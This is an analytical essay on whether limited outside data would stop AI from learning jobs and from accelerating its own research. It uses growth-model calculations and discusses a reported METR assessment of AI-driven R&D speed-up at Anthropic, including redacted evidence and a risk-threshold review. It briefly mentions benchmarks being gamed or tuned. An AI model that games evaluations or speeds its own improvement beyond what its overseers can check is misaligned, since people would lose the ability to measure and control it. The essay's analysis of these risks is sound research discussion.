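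### What only a market can reveal

Reed credits Hayek with the objection that some facts don't exist until people trade, but acknowledges that Ludwig von Mises made it first.

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Mises asked how a state that owned every factory and machine could decide how to use them. A product can be made in many ways, and a business compares their costs using market prices. But if nobody buys or sells machines, machines have no prices. Mises concluded that the planners could not tell which method wasted least, however intelligent they were.

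Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and temporary, such as which ship is sailing half empty. No central office could collect all of it in time, but prices let people act on it. In his example, the price of tin rises because a source dries up or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Tin users all over the world cut back in response, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

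Reed's claim is stronger than the one Hayek made in 1945, because the half-empty ship in Hayek's example exists whether or not the central office knows about it. It is closer to Hayek's 1968 lecture, which described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. In the 1930s, the economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short, but that method still needs real buyers to respond.

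An AI company is in a much better position than Mises's planners because it doesn't abolish the market, so it can look up what steel, office space and accountants cost today. It lacks only the prices of things nobody has sold yet and the reactions of people nobody has asked. How much this matters depends on the skill. Proving a theorem, calculating whether a bridge will stand and finding a flaw in a program don't require knowing what people want. Nobody knows in advance whether a drug works, but the missing facts are about bodies, and they come from experiments rather than markets. But pricing a new product or running an election campaign depends heavily on what people will want.

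Language models can predict some preferences. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions in each person's place. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own two weeks later. So a company that has interviewed people might be able to simulate their settled opinions. We learn much less from the study about how people would react to a product they have never seen, or to an opponent who has changed tactics.

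Someone can be skilled at a job without already knowing people's preferences. No human marketing manager knows what next year's customers will pay, but a good one knows how to find out cheaply. Suppose a shop wants to know whether a new product page raises the share of visitors who buy from 5% to 6%. By a standard statistical rule, it needs about 8,100 visitors for each version of the page. A small online shop with 100 visitors a day would wait more than five months, while a site with a million a day would have enough in under half an hour. A cleverer analyst could suggest better pages to test but couldn't remove the random variation in visitors' choices. Hayek's argument therefore implies a limit on how much an AI can know before it gathers real-world data, but the same limit applies to every human competitor.

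Even good recordings would go out of date if, as Bradley suggests, jobs change as AI takes over parts of them. If new material arrives at a rate of *f* a month and a fraction δ of the stock becomes obsolete each month, the useful stock levels off at

*f*/δ.

Forethought's 1,000 people would supply about 83 years of experience a month. Even if a quarter of the stock became obsolete every month, which would be extremely fast, continuous recording would maintain about 333 years of current material. So Bradley is right that a company couldn't collect everything once and then work only from its data centre. But the data would be sufficient as long as somebody kept adding to it, and some of the new data could come from the AI's own work.

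### Experiments that take their own time

Some practice takes a long time to gather because the outcome takes a long time to appear. To find out whether a drug helps patients survive for five years, researchers have to wait five years. They can use an earlier sign, such as a smaller tumour, but that is a proxy and can mislead. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported around 1990, doctors gave heart patients drugs known to suppress irregular heartbeats. More of those patients died than of the patients who took a placebo.

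A survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, suggests that testing is already falling behind. The 637 American and British scientists surveyed said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

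Checking AI's output takes time too. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Hall points out that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The figures are also the scientists' own impressions. A longer list of ideas could include many that aren't worth testing.

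Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, give one reason why AI hasn't relieved the later stages. They studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. If physical experiments take half of a project's time, doing everything else instantly would only double its speed.

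Automated laboratories could run more experiments at once. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

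AI could still speed up slow sciences by choosing better experiments. If better selection raises the share of tested hypotheses that turn out to be true from one in twenty to one in five, a laboratory makes four times as many discoveries with the same number of tests. Better predictions could also reduce the number of successive trials needed (*k* in the earlier formula), but not the length of each trial (*d*).

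### Why would firms hand over their data?

Forethought worries more about firms than about cameras. A firm's records may be what gives it an advantage, and competitors could use an AI that had learned from those records. Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Its main answer is an exclusive deal in which the AI company trains a copy of its model on the firm's data, and that copy works only for that firm. The firm keeps its advantage, which now lies in an AI as well as in its staff. Each copy would learn more slowly than if firms pooled their data. If a hundred similar firms each insisted on a private copy, each copy would have a hundredth of the combined experience.

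Exclusivity may be expensive. In the market for environments, two founders told Barber and Denain, AI companies pay about four to five times as much for exclusive use. Private copies of a model could also be expensive to run. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, explains that chips are efficient only when they handle many requests to the same model at once, more than 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek V3. One person using a private copy might need over 100 times as much computing power per request. This would matter less if a small add-on could store what the AI learned about a firm. If that learning changes the whole model instead, exclusive deals would suit banks much better than village solicitors.

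Patel expects AI companies to use both rewards and threats, perhaps by subsidising customers who let the model learn from difficult, valuable work and withholding their best models from those who refuse. Some customers already find the money tempting. 虎嗅网 reports that the founder of a profitable AI app asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, and the friend told him to stop making products and sell data instead. Chinese buyers reportedly pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, about $150 to $440, for a record of one user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work.

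Others have good reasons to refuse. After four terabytes of data leaked from Mercor, the company faced a class action and Meta suspended its work with it. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Forethought lists further obstacles, including employees who resist training their replacements, laws on customer data, and owners who hold out for more money or like running their business. But Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". Forethought thinks competition will overcome most of these obstacles, because a firm that refuses AI will struggle once a rival has adopted it.

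This is plausible for competitive industries, which is where Forethought applies it. A public hospital or a tax office has no competitors, and its patients or taxpayers may object to any sale. Even a willing firm needs time to negotiate and to check that the AI company can keep its information confidential. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within about a year, which leaves little time for those steps.

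### Learning from customers

Complete isolation is a thought experiment, since AI companies already serve more than a billion people. For their survey, Codreanu and colleagues also analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, which shows that a company can learn a good deal about the work people bring to it. Chats also include some feedback. In Liao and colleagues' data, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests. But a chat rarely shows whether the experiment succeeded, so it is better evidence of whether a scientist liked an answer than of whether the answer worked.

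An AI that kept learning in customers' workplaces would see more of the results. A million copies working for one month would gain about 83,000 years of experience, 250 times as much as Forethought's recordings for a single job. Patel suggested in *Thoughts on AI progress* that the returns would diminish. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might find nothing important that the others had missed. He guessed that improvement would follow a power law in the number of copies, so each further gain would require multiplying the number of copies.

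Diminishing returns support Forethought's argument if a job consists mostly of common situations, because a modest number of workplaces would then provide enough practice. The number of workplaces matters more in jobs like driving, where much of the difficulty comes from rare events. An event that happens once in 10,000 years of work has about a 10% chance of happening to at least one of a thousand copies in a year, but would happen about a hundred times a year across a million copies. Wide deployment would therefore remain valuable in such jobs long after the AI had learned the routine work.

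Patel has changed his mind about how continual learning would affect competition. In December 2025 he expected rivals to copy any breakthrough before the first company could dominate the market. By August 2026 he thought that the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn from it and extend its lead. Keeping a model internal would then put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic had used Claude Mythos internally since February but did not release it publicly until June, and Patel points out that a rival who released a slightly worse model in February would have had four extra months of learning from customers. This would push companies to release models early, unless four months of automated research inside the company improved a model more than learning from customers would.

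## Would a shortage of outside data stop AI research from accelerating?

AI research is the job an isolated loop has the best chance of mastering, because the work already happens inside the data centre, whereas an AI that is going to run a restaurant has to learn about restaurants somewhere outside it. Reed partly accepts this when he makes an exception for coding at companies that are their own customers. If a shortage of outside data can stop acceleration even in AI research, there will be no software intelligence explosion.

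### The laboratory as a workplace

If a model keeps misjudging why training runs crash, its developers can see what it got wrong from their logs of every crash. Forethought points out that the company could then have AI systems think for a long time to produce good demonstrations, write tests for the skill, or build RL environments around it. None of this requires customers' permission, and human researchers can help until the systems overtake them.

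The experiments don't use up data either, because a researcher can compare fifty training methods on the same text. The progress that forecasters extrapolate also consists of getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, so Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem.

The laboratory can also test a new model's research ability fairly directly by giving it AI research to do, even though gamed benchmarks may mislead the laboratory about whether the model would make a good lawyer. If one model reaches a given result with fewer chips than its predecessor needed, it is better at that part of the job. Such tests are expensive at full scale, and someone still has to decide which results matter, but they resemble the actual job much more closely than Reed's test of presidential skill does.

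Companies may still need a lot of new data before the loop can start. Forethought concedes that companies have plenty of code but far fewer records of good research taste, the judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly between tasks, companies may have to record researchers' screens and build training environments for most parts of the research process. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

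Taste would matter even more once the loop was running, because badly chosen experiments would waste time on a laboratory's fixed stock of chips. A company could test models' taste by having them design experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, so that programming skill has little effect. It could then compare how much computing power the models and human experts need to reach the same result.

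### When the loop speeds up

Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a given number of chips. A common model of research says that, once AI does the work, *A* grows at the rate

*dA*/*dt* = *c* × *A*^(1 + *p* − *q*).

Here *c* is a constant. Better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, and *p* is the return to that extra research effort. *q* is how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If *p* and *q* were equal, *A* would grow by the same percentage every month. Growth speeds up if *p* is larger than *q*, that is, if *r* = *p*/*q* is above 1. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(*q* − *p*) times as long as the one before.

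With *p* = 1.5 and *q* = 1, for example, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 8.4 and the third 5.9. The times shrink so fast that even an endless series of doublings has a finite total:

12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

Hardware limits would eventually end the doubling, but the first six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, would take only about 35 months.

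Now suppose that a shortage of data makes each step take longer. The effect depends on whether the penalty stays the same or grows.

| Data penalty | First three steps (months) | First six steps together (months) | All steps together (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8.4, 5.9 | 35 | 40 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18, 12.6, 8.8 | 53 | 60 |
| Penalty grows by a fifth at each step | 12, 10.1, 8.5 | 49 | 75 |
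| Penalty grows by half at each step | 12, 12.6, 13.2 | 82 | No finite total |

A constant penalty lowers *c* but doesn't change *p* or *q*, so it delays the explosion without preventing it. A growing penalty acts like a larger *q*. If the penalty grows by 50% at every step, each step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the last, *r* falls from 1.5 to about 0.95, and acceleration ends. The threshold in this example is penalty growth of 43% per step.

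A laboratory would find it hard to tell from early experience which kind of penalty it faced. Over the first two steps, the constant penalty in the table slows research more than the one that grows by half, with a total of about 31 months against 25.

### Two penalties that may be constant

Forethought's main concern about data quality is that companies have so far improved their data by extracting what people already know. They filter web pages, pay former bankers for demonstrations, and have models rebuild complicated software that people wrote. These methods bring the data closer to what Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data easily available from human experts or from things people have made.

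An AI that does better research than any person has little to gain from more human demonstrations. It has to use scarce computing power to reason its way to better work than any it has seen, then train on the results. It also has to build environments that teach it to write better software than any that exists. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Training data in many areas has been approaching the limit of human ability for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which Forethought considers plausible, then running out of useful human demonstrations probably slows research only a little.

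Forethought calls its other penalty the "paradigm tax". When AI first matches human researchers, it will do so partly because it has learned from an enormous amount of writing about their methods. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, and could not have learned it nearly as well from the original paper. When AI researchers replace the transformer with something better, they can write papers about the replacement, but a learner with poor sample efficiency won't get far with only a handful of papers. An AI that matches people at using existing techniques could therefore fall behind them when using new ones that it invented.

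The AI researchers could generate millions of worked examples of the new technique, which would take some computing power. They could also improve the learning algorithm until a short write-up is enough to teach it. Or they could avoid techniques that are hard to teach, but that would also slow progress, because some of those techniques would have been good.

Forethought thinks neither penalty would stop progress from accelerating. Lacking data from anyone smarter makes it harder to get from human-level AI to the next level, but it makes the step after that harder by about the same amount. Similarly, every new technique starts without a literature, whether it replaces the transformer or a later architecture. More optimistically, Forethought suggests that the lack of a literature might slow AI only once, since a learner that can master one undocumented technique can probably master the next.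 In either case, *r* would stay the same. Even if the two penalties together doubled the length of the explosion, which is more than Forethought expects, the explosion in the example would take 80 months instead of 40.

The argument shows that data would be missing at every stage, but not that replacing it would be equally hard at every stage. The difficulty depends largely on how easily results can be checked. A laboratory can easily check whether a new program runs faster, however clever the program is. If an AI judges that a line of research will prove useful three generations of models later, the only reliable check may be to pursue it. Replacing the missing data would become harder if research came to depend more on judgements like this.

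New techniques may also build on one another. An AI learning the sixth may need to understand the previous five, none of which people wrote about. This burden would grow with each technique unless later models could reuse the examples generated for earlier ones, which they probably could. The automated researchers would also be working to improve sample efficiency, which would reduce the number of examples needed to learn each technique. I know of no measurement that shows whether these savings would outweigh the added burden.

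In the example, the penalty would have to grow by 43% at every step to end acceleration, which would be severe. Much slower growth would be enough if *r* were only slightly above 1. With *p* = 1.1 and *q* = 1, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last, so a penalty that grew by only about 7% per step would end acceleration.

### How high is r?

To estimate *r* from history, we divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's annual spending on computing grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and its staff by about 2.3. If two thirds of research spending goes on computing and one third on people, we can weight the two growth rates in the same way. A common estimate for software efficiency in that period is threefold growth a year. In natural logarithms, these factors are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1, so

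*r* = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This figure is for a company that keeps buying chips. In a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows, so on the simplest assumptions we multiply *r* by labour's weight, which gives 0.32. On these numbers the loop would slow down even with no shortage of data.

Both the weights and the growth in software efficiency are uncertain. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has a weight of 0.55. Epoch AI's best guess for the growth in software efficiency was tenfold a year, but it warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The table shows *r* for each combination of weights and software growth, with a fixed stock of chips.

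| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Labour weight 0.33 | Labour weight 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 10 times | 0.66 | 1.20 |

Only the most favourable combination gives an explosion, and Herbie Bradley's criticism of growth models makes even that one doubtful. In a reply to Forethought, he argues that *r* is lower if data is counted as a separate input rather than as part of software. If outside data makes up a fifth of research input (an invented figure) and has grown as fast as the other inputs, labour's weight falls from 0.55 to 0.44. In a laboratory whose supply of outside data has stopped growing, *r* then falls from 1.20 to 0.96.

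The size of this correction depends on how much past progress came from data that a laboratory couldn't have made for itself. The calculation also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing data. If some outside data is indispensable, research will eventually go no faster than that data arrives, whatever the value of *r*, and the same is true of chips.

Forethought also concedes that some algorithms work better in larger training runs, and that progress might have been half as fast if companies had never scaled those runs up. That would halve *r*, which Forethought accepts could very plausibly prevent an explosion. It treats this as a shortage of computing power, separate from its argument about data. That distinction is fair, but a shortage of computing power could still stop the loop.

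Other errors make the estimate of *r* too low. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the growth in research effort and raise *r*. Measuring effort by the number of published papers gives central estimates of *r* above 1 for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning, but the margins of error are very wide and the estimates are not corrected for a fixed stock of chips.

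The model may also be unreliable when so much changes at once. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and it puts no limit on how many can usefully work at the same time. It therefore implies that enough AI researchers could make enormous progress in five minutes, although many experiments take longer than that and some need the results of earlier ones.

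Experiments could provide better numbers. Researchers could vary algorithms and training data separately, as Patel and Han did with small models. A company could randomly assign computing budgets to its teams and measure how much less the teams with smaller budgets discover. It could also test whether improvements found in small training runs still help in large ones, but a conclusive test would require a frontier training run, which very few organisations could afford.

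### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

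METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on this scale have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

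The estimate depends on the method and on which models are included. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the scale may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results for public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

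METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

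Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. We would need these to estimate *r* for Anthropic, or to see whether data was holding its researchers back. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public has to take this largely on trust.

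METR's record of criticising Anthropic gives some reason for that trust. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

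The assessment is limited mainly by the kind of task it covers. Benchmarks consist mostly of work with clear answers, Anthropic's are increasingly saturated, and METR considers the link between benchmark scores and broader ability uncertain. Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's models were improving much more slowly on tasks its employees assigned than on benchmarks. If the same is true at Anthropic, progress on the index could double in pace with a much smaller gain in useful research. But much of AI research consists of writing code and running well-defined experiments, so the index should be a better guide to research ability than to the ability to manage a hospital.

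### From a doubled pace to an explosion

A doubled pace doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Even if *r* were 0.5, a large addition of AI labour would speed up research for a while, until the remaining ideas became too hard to find. We also need to know how much labour it took to double the pace, and whether AI can keep adding more.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out the first of these. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Overall progress comes from better software and from larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast as before for overall progress to double its pace. If software previously supplied two thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if it supplied half, three times as fast. Cotra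 uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

Software progress in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its previous trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra estimates roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra compares a tenfold increase to a researcher living through ten days for every day outside, which is worth much more than nine assistants.

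Cotra calls METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The next doubling, to four times the past pace, would require software progress to be 5.5 to 7 times as fast as it was. That would take about 30 to 50 times the old amount of labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This may be achievable, because each copy of a model is cheap compared with a human researcher, but the increase in labour is several times the one that produced the first doubling.

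Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. With Greenblatt's weights, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays on its earlier trend, but only twice as much if computing power doubles too. Tadepalli concludes that this extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can run many more experiments without making its main training runs any larger. The contribution of extra computing power would matter a good deal in a software intelligence explosion, where the chips for more experiments would not be available.

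The disagreement affects what we can learn about the feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks the assessment gives strong evidence for the first link, because a moderate rise in capability produced a large rise in useful labour. He draws a more limited conclusion about the second link. Research roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power, which is evidence against economists who expect such a shortage to slow research immediately, but a shortage could still slow it later. If Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments grew faster too, even this conclusion is too strong.

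Davidson is the main defender of the view that a shortage of data won't stop an intelligence explosion, but he calls the evidence for an explosion far from overwhelming and says it "could go either way". He is much more confident that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is more sceptical about the whole process. His *State of play of AI progress* discusses what could slow an intelligence explosion and explains why he doesn't expect *AI 2027* to come true. Mowshowitz considers a twofold speed-up in AI research to be several months ahead of that scenario's schedule. The scenario's forecast for the pace of research has therefore been good so far, but the speed-up doesn't show that its later leap to superintelligence at every cognitive task will happen.

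The assessment also doesn't show what would happen if the outside data stopped. Throughout the period METR studied, Anthropic had customers, employed experts and could buy new training tasks. If those inputs grew quickly, part of the acceleration that METR credits to AI may depend on them. A company could test this by giving one group of automated researchers a fixed stock of outside data for several months while a comparable group continued to receive more. If the two groups progressed at the same pace and both kept speeding up, Bradley's correction would be small. If the group with the fixed stock fell further behind with each new model, the penalty for lacking new outside data would be growing.

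A growing penalty would prevent an explosion, but research would still be faster than it was before automation. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the loop never accelerated by itself, and he doubts society could cope with that pace.
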